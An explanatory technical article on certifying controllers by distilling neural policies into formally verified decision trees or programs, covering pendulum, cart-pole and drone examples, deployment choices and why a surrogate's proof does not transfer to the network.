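# Shipping a verified surrogate in place of a neural policy as a way to certify a controller

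## What are the options once a neural policy has been distilled into a verified surrogate?

A neural policy is a neural network trained to control a machine. It takes in the machine's current state and returns a control action, such as a motor torque. Neural policies can perform very well, but engineers find it hard to prove that one is safe. Since the late 2010s, researchers have therefore tried training a decision tree or a short program, called a surrogate, to imitate the network, and then proving that the surrogate is safe. The training step is called distillation. The proof step is called formal verification, and it shows mathematically that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property. Engineers then have two controllers for the same machine and must decide which one to install.

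### A pendulum in a closed loop

A common test machine is the inverted pendulum, a rod that pivots at its lower end and falls over unless a motor keeps it upright. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use it as their running example because balancing scooters and drones pose a similar problem. Two numbers make up its state: the angle θ between the rod and the vertical, and the angular velocity ω, the rate at which that angle changes. The action a is the motor's torque. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) gives the equations of motion:

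```
rate of change of θ  =  ω
rate of change of ω  =  (g/ℓ)·sin θ  −  (β/mℓ²)·ω  +  a/(mℓ²)
```

Here g is gravitational acceleration, m the pendulum's mass, ℓ its length and β a damping coefficient. In the second line, gravity pulls the rod further over, damping slows it, and the last term is the motor's contribution.

A digital controller acts in steps. It reads the state, holds one torque for a fraction of a second, then reads the state again. Take a pendulum of 0.15 kg and half a metre, with β at 0.1 and steps of 0.05 seconds, and let it lean 0.1 radians (about 6°) from a standstill. With no torque, the rod is falling away from the vertical at about 0.1 radians per second by the end of the first step. With a torque of −0.1 newton metres it is moving back towards the vertical at about 0.035 radians per second. Either way, the new state is the controller's next input. Control engineers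 call this arrangement a closed loop, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it in one line:

```
next state = f(x, π(x))
```

where x is the current state, π the controller and f the physics. A classifier of photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. A controller does: its past actions help to determine every later input.

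A safety property holds if no run from any permitted starting state ever enters an unsafe state. In Zhu and colleagues' pendulum task, every run starts within 20° of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 20° per second. A state is unsafe if the lean reaches 90° or the angular velocity reaches 90° per second. A stricter version of the task makes any lean beyond 23° unsafe.

### Why engineers use networks, and why proofs about them are hard

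A standard linear controller can balance a pendulum, so a neural network is worth using only if it performs better. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), a neural network outperformed the standard linear controller on a physical two-wheeled inverted pendulum, both at holding a position and at following a changing target. For racing drones, *SkyDreamer* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which fully neural policies beat conventional stacks of control loops, and a 2025 championship in which a neural controller beat human world-champion pilots. Neural racing controllers still fail sometimes. The most reliable network in *MonoRace* (2026) succeeded on 88.4% of 43 flights, although development or hardware problems caused most of the mishaps.

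Testing alone cannot settle whether such a policy is safe. Zhu and colleagues ran their pendulum network 1,000 times on the 23° task, for 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each, and the pendulum entered the unsafe set in 60 runs. Testing can miss failures that are rarer than this. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examines a decision tree for cart-pole, a related task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The tree's test scores were near the maximum, and it failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test campaign of ordinary size would very likely have missed all 12.

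A proof has to cover every starting state at once, and the closed loop makes this difficult. A verifier usually follows a whole set of states forward in time. It can rarely compute the exact set, so it computes a somewhat larger one that certainly contains it. The excess carries into the next step and grows. After a few hundred steps, the computed set for the pendulum may stretch past 23° even though no real run leans that far, and the attempt is inconclusive. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this loosening of bounds over long horizons. It also describes a difficulty in the policy itself, where small, individually harmless errors can add up to a violation much later. Checks of single decisions are the most mature tools in the field, but they cannot detect this accumulation.

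Methods for proving properties of networks directly are also improving. Detailleur and colleagues proved that their network stabilises the two-wheeled pendulum from a region of states around the upright position. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, present a tool that returned results on 10 of 12 standard benchmarks, more than any of its five rivals. It took 0.2 seconds to compute the states that a pendulum can reach over 20 steps, although the property specified for that benchmark is false and so could not be proved. None of the six tools could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps, and Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle". An engineer with a small network and a simple machine may therefore not need a surrogate. The case for using one gets stronger as the network gets larger and the proof has to cover a longer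 time.

### How engineers distil and check a surrogate

To distil a neural policy, engineers run a controller in simulation, record the states that it passes through, and note which action the network would take in each. They then train a decision tree, or fit the unknown numbers in a short program, to reproduce those actions. Usually they repeat the process with the surrogate in control, so that the training data include the states to which the surrogate's own mistakes lead. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of tested states in which the surrogate and the network pick the same action. The results can be very small. For the original pendulum task, Zhu and colleagues obtained a program of one line:

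```
a = −12.05·θ − 5.87·ω
```

If the rod leans to the right and is falling to the right, both terms are negative and the motor pushes left. Training a network first can make such a formula easier to find. On a variant of the task with a tight torque limit, Zhu and colleagues could not train the linear program directly, despite many attempts at tuning. A network trained well, and using it as a guide, they quickly found a linear program that met the limit.

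A decision-tree surrogate is easier to verify because it compares one state variable at a time with a threshold, which divides the state space into boxes with a single action each. König and colleagues' verifier starts with the box of all permitted starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds. It moves each piece forward one step under that piece's action, checks whether any piece touches the unsafe set, and repeats the process. If none does, the tree is proven safe for the number of steps checked. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample, a region of states from which the tree appears to fail, which engineers can use to retrain it. The counterexample may be a false alarm because the verifier rounds its boxes outwards.

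A safety proof that covers only a few steps can miss later failures. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proved a distilled cart-pole tree safe for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. The proof took 1.5 seconds to compute. König and colleagues later trained trees by the same method and selected three with high scores. All three passed the ten-step check, but two failed in concrete runs before step 200.

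Zhu and colleagues avoid the step limit by looking for an invariant, a set of safe states that the pendulum never leaves once it is inside. They describe the set with a polynomial E in θ and ω, and ask a solver to find coefficients that meet three conditions:

- E is positive at every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

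If the polynomial is at or below zero when a run starts, it can then never rise above zero during the run. It is above zero in every unsafe state, so the run stays safe however long it lasts. One linear formula was not enough for the 23° task, so the verified program has three branches, each with its own linear formula and polynomial. The search for this program took about 18 minutes on a desktop computer.

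### Three ways to ship the result

Suppose a manufacturer of balancing scooters now holds a neural policy, a surrogate and a proof about the surrogate. It has three choices.

Choice (a) is to ship the surrogate and discard the network.

```
sensors → surrogate → motor → pendulum → back to sensors
```

One option is to ship the surrogate in place of the network. The surrogate then issues every command, so the proof applies to the deployed controller. The network is used only to build the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues intended their decision trees to be used this way. They wanted policies that engineers could verify efficiently, and they evaluated the trees as controllers in their own right.

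Choice (b) is to ship the network together with a verified fallback, a second controller that comes with a safety proof.

```
sensors → neural policy ─────→ runtime monitor → motor → pendulum → back to sensors
                                     ↑
sensors → verified fallback ─────────┘
```

The network issues the commands most of the time, and the fallback takes over when the runtime monitor finds that the network's next action could lead out of the proved set of states. The proof applies to the fallback. Zhu and colleagues install their pendulum network this way, with the distilled program as the fallback. The surrogate is convenient because it already has a proof and tends to agree with the network, but any controller with its own proof can serve, including a hand-designed linear one, and the manufacturer then doesn't need distillation. König and colleagues point out a lasting drawback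 of such arrangements, which is that the protective component must be provably safe and must stay in the machine for as long as the network does.

Choice (c) is to ship the network alone and cite the surrogate's proof in its favour.

```
sensors → neural policy → motor → pendulum → back to sensors

in the paperwork only: surrogate + proof
```

One option is to deploy the network and verify only the surrogate. The argument for safety would be that the surrogate is safe and the network behaves almost identically. This doesn't prove that the network is safe, because it may act differently in exactly the states that matter, as Zhu and colleagues warn about their own program. Even a very small error rate can cause failure. In *BehaVerify* (2026), a drone controller with an accuracy of 0.9995 could get stuck repeating one action and never reach its target.

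Published work has come close to choice (c). In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of small teams of simulated drones into trees that matched the networks in 97.9% of tested states. They verified a model built from the trees, then ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes and found that the safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is useful statistical evidence about the networks, and Farooq and Iqbal don't present it as more than that. They state that their method verifies an abstraction and not the networks directly, and they call their own worst-case mathematical link between the two "vacuous". They recommend a runtime monitor for deployment, which would turn choice (c) into something like choice (b).

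### What an authority approves

Certification is an authority's decision that a particular product may enter service. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, submits the product in a fixed configuration, with a specific motor, sensors, control software version and parameter values, along with test results, analyses and any proofs. The authority judges whether that evidence shows that the product meets the rules, and its approval applies to that configuration. Retraining the network or fitting a different motor changes the configuration, so the manufacturer must then show that the old evidence still applies or produce new evidence.

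The authority therefore examines the deployed controller, the exact software that issues commands in service. For the scooter under choice (a), that is a few lines of arithmetic. Under choice (b), it is the network, the monitor, the switching mechanism and the fallback working together. Under choice (c), it is the network. The controller's size matters to the engineers who work with it as well as to the authority. *dtControl2+ε* (2026), which describes a tool for turning large controllers into compact decision trees, mentions that engineers are reluctant to use controllers they cannot understand, and so cannot sensibly maintain and certify.

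Verification researchers often say they have "certified" a controller, or found a "certificate" for it, when they mean they have proved a mathematical statement about a model of it. The polynomial E is a certificate in this sense. Such a proof is not an approval, though an authority may accept it as part of the evidence and will also want to know how well the model matches the scooter.

The manufacturer can ship the surrogate, so that the verified component controls the system, but this loses whatever the network did better. Shipping the network with a fallback can keep that performance, but the manufacturer must then justify a larger product whose usual controller has no proof.

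## Why does the surrogate's proof not cover the network?

A safety proof for a surrogate applies to one particular closed loop. It covers every run of

```
next state = f(x, surrogate(x))
```

that begins in a permitted starting state. If engineers install the network, the machine follows a different rule:

```
next state = f(x, network(x))
```

The network and the surrogate produce the same run as long as they pick the same actions. At the first state where they pick different actions, the runs can diverge, and the machine may then enter states that the surrogate never reaches and the verifier never examined. A proof based on an invariant has the same limit. It guarantees that from any state in the safe set, the surrogate's action keeps the machine in the set, but the network's action from the same state may take it out.

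An invented example shows how little disagreement this takes. A warehouse cart drives along a corridor of 100 squares towards a charging dock on the last square. A side passage of the same length runs alongside, and its last square is an open stairwell. The cart can move forward one square or cross to the square beside it in the other passage. Every run starts on the first square of the corridor.

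The surrogate moves forward in every state. Its safety is easy to prove because its only run goes straight down the corridor to the dock. The network also moves forward in every state except square 60 of the corridor, where it crosses into the side passage. From there it moves forward 40 squares and falls down the stairs. The two controllers agree in 197 of the 198 states where the cart still has a decision to make, a fidelity of 99.5%, but the network fails in every run. The surrogate would also fall if someone put it in the side passage, but its proof doesn't have to consider the side passage because the surrogate never enters it.

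Bastani and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same kind, about reward instead of safety. A player starts in the middle of a row of states. The largest reward lies down a turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. With a limit of 99 steps, a policy that always goes left differs from the best policy only about 1% of the time, but it misses the turning and collects nothing. Always going right collects more than 98 of the 99 available points, despite differing from the best policy almost all the time. Their distillation algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to training states in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. This makes damaging disagreements rarer, but the tree can still have them.

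Searching for a surrogate that can be proven safe can make the surrogate behave less like the network. Zhu and colleagues score candidate programs by how closely they follow the network, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state, and revise the program until a proof succeeds. On the 23° pendulum task, this produced a program that was proven safe from a network that failed in about 6% of runs, so the program's proof would not have justified shipping the network.

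### A fault in the tree that the network did not share

Failures do not carry over reliably either. Bastani and colleagues found this in 2018 with a simplified version of the video game Pong. The controller slides an 8-unit paddle along the bottom edge of a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high, and the game ends if the paddle misses the ball. Their neural network achieved the maximum score of 250 time steps, averaged over 50 runs. VIPER distilled it into a 31-node tree, which also played perfectly.

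To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again from the new position. The limit of 40 steps assumes that the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step. An automatic solver, given the physics and the tree as a set of linear inequalities, searched for a run that breaks this rule and found one. If play begins with the ball close to the screen's edge, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and can let the ball past.

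The network did not have this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The discovery therefore did not show whether the network was correct, and the network still had no proof, only a perfect score in 50 runs.

Either of two repairs was enough. One added a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the tree had been playing badly. The other left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. Neither proof covers the network, because the extra node changes only the tree and nobody verified the network with the longer paddle.

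An engineer can easily test a counterexample on the network by starting a simulation in the same state. König and colleagues distilled 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and found failing runs for 20 of them. The starting states of those runs would make good test cases for the network that the trees imitated, but they are not evidence against it until someone runs the network from them. There is no equally easy way to test a proof on the network, because a proof covers infinitely many states.

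### Verified trees and simulated networks

Farooq and Iqbal tried to connect trees and networks by measurement. In their task, three, five or seven simulated drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one square, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight squares. It can detect targets only within two squares, so the messages matter. Most of the results are for teams of five.

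Each drone's network was distilled into a tree with about 1,800 decision nodes, using 100,000 recorded decisions. Trees that received only the drone's raw observations matched the network in 78.2% of tested states. The match rate rose to 97.9% when the trees received 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from nearby drones.

Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a random process. The model starts the drones on random squares and sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, more often at leaves where the network's recorded actions were mixed. A model of all five drones would be too large, so PRISM checked them two at a time, with statistical stand-ins for the others. Farooq and Iqbal added up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. If those ten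 figures are right, the sum is an upper limit on the probability of any collision.

The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%, and the probability of a boundary violation was 2.1%, against a limit of 5%. It failed a requirement that drones specialise in different roles, and another that the team capture all the targets within 200 steps in at least half of the runs. The team did so in 43.8%.

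That last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Farooq and Iqbal say the team met a separate requirement to capture at least three targets in 70% of runs. With three targets and a 200-step limit, this looks like the same event that the figure measures. They also report a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks, but in their later simulations the networks captured all the targets in only 48.2% of runs. The definitions may differ in a way they do not explain.

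All of these probabilities except the networks' own success rates describe a model built from trees. To find out about the networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran them through 10,000 simulated runs and compared six of the 18 figures:

| Event in a run | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation | Difference (points) | Stated 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
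| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

They write that the safety differences all lie within the 95% intervals, but as printed, none of them does. For collisions and boundary violations, the excess is small enough to come from rounding, but for keeping distance, the difference is twice the interval. The intervals match the sampling error expected from 10,000 runs of the networks, so a difference well outside them means that the model and the networks behave differently. The networks did better on all six measures, but the method does not guarantee that networks will do better than the model.

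The simulations are useful evidence even without the trees. A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 runs in 10,000, so the networks' true rate is almost certainly below 1% when drones start on random squares. This conclusion doesn't extend to other starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal point out that clustered or adversarial starts could give a different safety profile. They can rerun PRISM for such starts without distilling again, but they would need new simulations to learn how the networks behave.

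The paper also claims that the collision figure for seven drones stays well below the 1% limit after allowing for error from the statistical stand-ins, but its own numbers contradict this. It puts the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair of drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the possible error is 1.68 points, which exceeds the limit even before adding the 0.41% that the model gave for that team. For five drones, the total is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, also over the limit. The true error could be larger still, because 0.08 is only how much the collision result changed when the calibration data was halved, and a sensitivity test like this doesn't establish a maximum error.

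In the abstract, Farooq and Iqbal write that their tests confirm that "verified safety properties transfer to the original networks". In the discussion, they list three approximations that separate the model from the networks (the distillation, the random actions at the leaves and the stand-ins for other drones) and claim no provably conservative bound. The discussion is the accurate account, because the tests showed that some figures for the trees and networks were close, whereas a proof transfers only if the network must be safe whenever the tree is.

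### How much fidelity a guarantee would need

Farooq and Iqbal also state a worst-case bound on the network's failure probability, and its derivation is short. Let a tree and a network start in the same state and meet the same random events. Their runs are identical until they first pick different actions. The network can therefore fail only if the tree fails too, or if they differ at least once. The chance of differing at least once is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. Write p for the tree's failure probability, H for the number of steps and ε for the average chance of differing at a step:

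```
P(network fails)  ≤  P(tree fails) + P(they differ at least once)
                  ≤  p + H·ε
```

At 97.9% fidelity, ε is 0.021, so over 200 steps H·ε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so an upper bound of 4.2 rules nothing out.

A run has 4.2 disagreements on average. If disagreements were independent, the share of runs without any would be 0.979^200, or about 1.4%. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so the true share may be higher.

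Even 4.2 disagreements per run is too low a count for a team, because Farooq and Iqbal define fidelity for each drone separately, and the team's run can change as soon as any one drone acts differently. Five drones would disagree with their trees 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21 times in an average run. The bound was already useless at 4.2, but the higher count means that distillation would have to improve further to make it useful. The trees' collision probability is 0.3% and the limit is 1%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements. To stay within that margin, five drones could disagree with their trees only once in about 143,000 decisions, a fidelity of 99.9993%. The test set of 20,000 decisions is too small to establish a rate that low.

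Most disagreements are harmless, which is why the simulated safety figures were much closer together than the bound guarantees. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was within two squares. But at 21 disagreements per run, that 7% is about one and a half per run, and a proof would have to show that they cause no collisions. When actions are continuous, as with a motor's torque, engineers can sometimes extend a proof to the network by proving that the control loop tolerates errors up to a certain size and that the network never differs from the surrogate by more than that.

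### Converting a network exactly

The problem disappears if the tree and the network pick the same action in every state. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build such a tree for a common type of network. The network must choose from a fixed list of actions, and its hidden units must be rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

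The method needs no training data, because it derives the tree from the network's weights. Once the units with positive input are known, every remaining quantity in the network is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The tree's upper nodes therefore test whether each unit's input is positive, one unit at a time. Further nodes compare the network's scores for the actions, and each leaf holds the action with the highest score. The algorithm omits any test whose result follows from earlier ones.

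The smallest example in the paper has one hidden unit, whose input is a state variable x₁, and three actions with scores of 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. If x₁ is zero or negative, the unit outputs zero and action 1 wins with its score of 0.001. If x₁ is positive, the unit outputs x₁, and action 3 wins once x₁ exceeds 0.001. The equivalent tree has three leaves:

```
if x₁ ≤ 0:            action 1
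else if x₁ ≤ 0.001:   action 1
else:                 action 3
```

Chang and colleagues prove that the converted tree and the network give the same output for every input. The two closed loops therefore have exactly the same runs, so a safety proof for the tree also holds for the network, and any real counterexample applies to both. They suggest verifying the tree and running the network. If the conversion is exact, a manufacturer can ship the network alone and validly cite the tree's proof.

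The drawback is that the tree can be very large. Chang and colleagues derive an upper bound on its size in which each hidden layer contributes a factor equal to its width raised to the power of the number of state variables. For a network with two hidden layers, doubling both widths multiplies the bound by 16 if the machine has two state variables, and by 256 if it has four, as cart-pole does. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the bound grows by a factor of almost 17 million. Actual trees can be much smaller than the bound, and all the networks in the experiments took less than a minute to convert. But these were small networks for simple tasks, such as one with two hidden layers of 32 units that drives a car out of a valley.

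Much of the verification problem also remains after conversion. Conversion made verification up to 21 times faster on the car task, but at most twice as fast on cart-pole. When Chang and colleagues encoded a whole cart-pole run as a single problem, they could not verify any controller beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours). With a looser method that encloses the reachable states in rectangles, they reached 25 steps. The verifier of König and colleagues cuts boxes exactly along a tree's thresholds, which requires each node to test a single variable. Each node of a converted tree instead tests a weighted sum of all the state variables, so the regions between its thresholds have slanted sides.

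Rounding can undo the equivalence. The theorem is about real numbers and assumes that the tree and the network break ties in the same way, but computers round their results. The network calculates one layer after another, while the tree uses weights that the conversion has already combined, so the two programs can round differently and land on opposite sides of a threshold. In the example above, a tiny difference is enough to change the action when x₁ is very close to 0.001, and the runs can diverge from there.

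König and colleagues saw a related effect with trees alone. Removing redundant branches from a tree does not change its policy, but it slightly changed the number of steps their verifier could prove, because of rounding near the thresholds. The verifier rounds outwards, so this effect cannot make an unsafe tree pass. For a converted tree's proof to cover the network's actual code, a verifier would also have to allow for either action in a narrow band around each threshold, wide enough to cover the rounding in both programs.

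## What does the proof guarantee once the surrogate itself is in control?

A manufacturer that installs the surrogate and discards the network no longer has to show that the two agree, because the verifier checked the surrogate's actions, and those are now the actions sent to the motor. How closely the surrogate matches the network still affects performance, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

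The proof is still about a model of the machine. If d stands for disturbances, such as a bump in the road, and the horizon n is the number of steps that the proof covers, the guarantee has this form:

```
for every starting state in the permitted set,
for every disturbance d within the assumed bounds,
and for every step up to the horizon n:
    next state = f(x, surrogate(x), d)  is a safe state
```

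Each line contains an assumption that someone has to check on the real machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They describe assumptions as a bridge, because a property of the model carries over to the machine only if all the assumptions hold there. Safety was the most common guarantee in these papers, but it often depended on where the system started, and many papers were vague about their assumptions about the sensors.

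### Two steps of a proof, with numbers

The box-splitting method that verifiers use for trees is simple enough to do by hand. Take the pendulum of 0.15 kg and half a metre again, with steps of 0.05 seconds. Ignore damping, replace sin θ with θ, and round the coefficients. A torque of 0.15 newton metres then changes the angular velocity by 0.2 radians per second in one step:

```
next θ = θ + 0.05·ω
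next ω = ω + θ + push

if θ ≤ 0:  push = +0.2   (to the right)
else:      push = −0.2   (to the left)
```

The last two lines are the whole decision tree. Suppose that every run starts with a lean between −0.05 and 0.05 radians and an angular velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, and that a lean of more than 0.1 radians in either direction is unsafe.

The box of starting states crosses the tree's threshold at θ = 0, so the verifier cuts it in two there. In the left half, the tree always pushes right. The smallest possible next lean is −0.05 + 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.055, and the largest is 0 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The next angular velocity lies between −0.1 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.05 and 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. These four numbers define a new box, and the right half gives its mirror image. Both new boxes cross the threshold again, so the verifier cuts each in two, which makes four pieces for the second step.

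| Step | Lean before | Angular velocity before | Push | Lean after | Angular velocity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | right | −0.055 to 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.1 | left | −0.005 to 0.055 | −0.3 to −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.055 to 0 | 0.05 to 0.3 | right | −0.0525 to 0.015 | 0.195 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.005 | 0.05 to 0.3 | left | 0.0025 to 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.105 |
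| 2 | −0.005 to 0 | −0.3 to −0.05 | right | −0.02 to −0.0025 | −0.105 to 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.055 | −0.3 to −0.05 | left | −0.015 to 0.0525 | −0.5 to −0.195 |

No box reaches a lean of 0.1, so the tree is safe for two steps. Six small calculations have covered infinitely many starting states.

The boxes include states that no run can reach. For example, the first new box includes a lean of −0.055 with an angular velocity of 0.3. A run reaches that lean only if it starts at a lean of −0.05 with an angular velocity of −0.1, which leaves it with an angular velocity of 0.05. The verifier keeps the impossible states because boxes are easy to store and cut. A "safe" verdict is still a proof because the boxes contain every real run, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, since the part of a box that overlaps the unsafe set may contain only impossible states.

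This tree is unsafe. From a lean of 0.05 and an angular velocity of 0.1, it keeps pushing left until the pendulum has passed the vertical, because it does not use the angular velocity. The pendulum reaches a lean of −0.112 at step 8. A verifier that stops after two steps, or even seven, does not detect this failure.

Longer horizons take more computation because the pieces multiply. A tree with ℓ leaves can produce up to ℓ^k pieces after k steps, so two leaves could give about 10^60 pieces after 200 steps. König and colleagues reduce the number of pieces by dropping any box that lies inside another box with the same action, which loses nothing. In practice, many boxes also fall entirely within one leaf, so they don't need to be cut.

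Another gap in the table is that it covers the pendulum only at the end of each step. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) describes a quadrotor that leaves its safety corridor between two checks and returns before the next one. The paper's verifier would catch this because it encloses the whole motion during each step.

### From ten steps to two hundred

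The cart-pole proof in the VIPER paper used a different technique. Bastani and colleagues wrote the entire run as one logical formula and used an automatic solver, Z3, to search for a starting state from which the pole falls too far. The state has four variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and each could start anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Z3 proved that no starting state in this range leads to such a fall. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough to match the network's perfect score.

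Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never falls while the cart moves to the right, but they proved it only for a linear approximation of the physics and only for ten steps, which is a fifth of a second at cart-pole's usual step of 0.02 seconds. The approximation is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but they didn't bound its error, so the proof strictly applies only to the linear system. They suggest finding an invariant to remove the ten-step limit, and enclosing the true physics between upper and lower bounds to avoid relying on the linear approximation.

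Their paper also shows how narrow a proven property can be. In another cart-pole experiment, they wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles at the upright position. Neither the network nor the tree distilled from it was stable. The tree still had a perfect score, because the score requires only that the pole stay above a certain height. They then distilled a tree from a classical controller instead and proved that it was stable.

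König and colleagues later tested how far such trees stay safe. They trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and with SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of imitating a network. They used the same range of starting states as Bastani and colleagues. A run failed if the pole leaned more than 0.2094 radians (12°) or the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre. They picked three trees from each method with near-maximum scores.

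All six trees passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one tree, it could prove safety for only 27 steps. These trees were new and the task was slightly different, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier ten-step proof.

The six trees without a 200-step proof aren't necessarily all unsafe, because the verifier ran out of memory on some of them and any violation it reported could have been a false alarm. Concrete runs confirmed failures for only two, the VIPER trees with depths of 3 and 10. The depth-10 tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure. The other VIPER tree and the three SYMPOL trees have neither a 200-step proof nor a known failing run.

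False alarms seem to be common on cart-pole. The boxes are only slightly too large after one step (the median excess is at most 0.02% of the width), but a slightly oversized box can cross a threshold that no real run crosses. The verifier must then follow an extra piece with the wrong action. König and colleagues split each of the starting regions behind 21 reported violations into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of the 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step where the verifier had reported a violation, so that alarm was false, though a real failure could still come later.

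### Repairing a tree with its counterexamples

König and colleagues built their verifier mainly to improve trees. When a box touches the unsafe set, their program, VESPA, traces it back through the recorded actions to the region it came from. Half of the new training runs start in such regions. The verifier checks the retrained tree, and the cycle repeats.

The first test was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. "Safe" here means that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The test used 12 SYMPOL trees, each retrained in five separate runs, for a total of 60 runs. Before retraining, none of the trees had a full proof, and the verifier could prove success for an average of 55.7% of the starting regions. Within five rounds of retraining, 53 of the 60 runs produced a tree with a full proof, and the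 mean return (the total reward in one attempt at the task) rose from 84 to 92. The same procedure without counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the improvement came from retraining and checking again.

False alarms were rare on this task. In a separate check of the original trees, 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a simulated run that missed the goal.

Cart-pole was harder. Over 48 runs, the mean number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 without counterexamples. The true figures may be higher because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs. No tree had a proof covering all 200 steps, and 92.7 steps is less than two seconds of balancing.

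The mean return on cart-pole also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. The median was still 492 after retraining, so a minority of trees must account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suspect that the retraining runs were too short. Those runs ended at step 200, whereas the return is measured over 500.

All the retrained trees came from SYMPOL, so the experiment doesn't measure how repair would affect a distilled tree's fidelity. Fidelity would probably fall, because the retraining doesn't reward agreement with a network. A manufacturer that ships only the tree can accept that loss as long as the repaired tree still performs well.

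### Limits in theory, and what works anyway

A faster verifier would help, but no verifier can settle every case. Schilling and colleagues studied whether a tree-controlled system always reaches a goal without entering an error state. With no time limit, this question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

The proof constructs trees that behave like computer programs. One state variable stores the current line of the program, and two others store counters. Each leaf carries out one instruction by adding to or subtracting from these variables. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. The physics is very simple, because the state changes by the amount of the action.

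With a finite horizon and the same simple physics, the question is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can answer it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the question is as hard as any other that can be answered within that limit. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many useful trees are much easier to verify. Schilling and colleagues distilled a network that flies a quadrotor along a planned path into a tree with 177 nodes. The quadrotor model has six state variables, and the flight lasts 30 control steps. Their verifier proved on a laptop, in at most 6.5 minutes, that the quadrotor stays in its corridor and reaches the goal. An earlier team had verified the network itself, but had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each taking 10 to 59 minutes.

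They even obtained a proof without a time limit, for this cart-pole tree:

```
if θ ≤ −0.014:        push left
else if ω ≤ −0.201:   push left
else:                 push right
```

The verifier repeatedly checks whether the newest boxes lie inside the set of states it has already explored. Once they all do, later steps cannot lead anywhere new, and the proof covers unlimited time. This happened within half a second of simulated motion, so the pole stays within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of upright forever.

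The proof covers only the pole. The tree does not take the cart's position as an input, and the explored set stopped growing only in the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart might still roll off the end of its track, which König and colleagues count as a failure. Safety can therefore mean quite different things in two papers on cart-pole trees.

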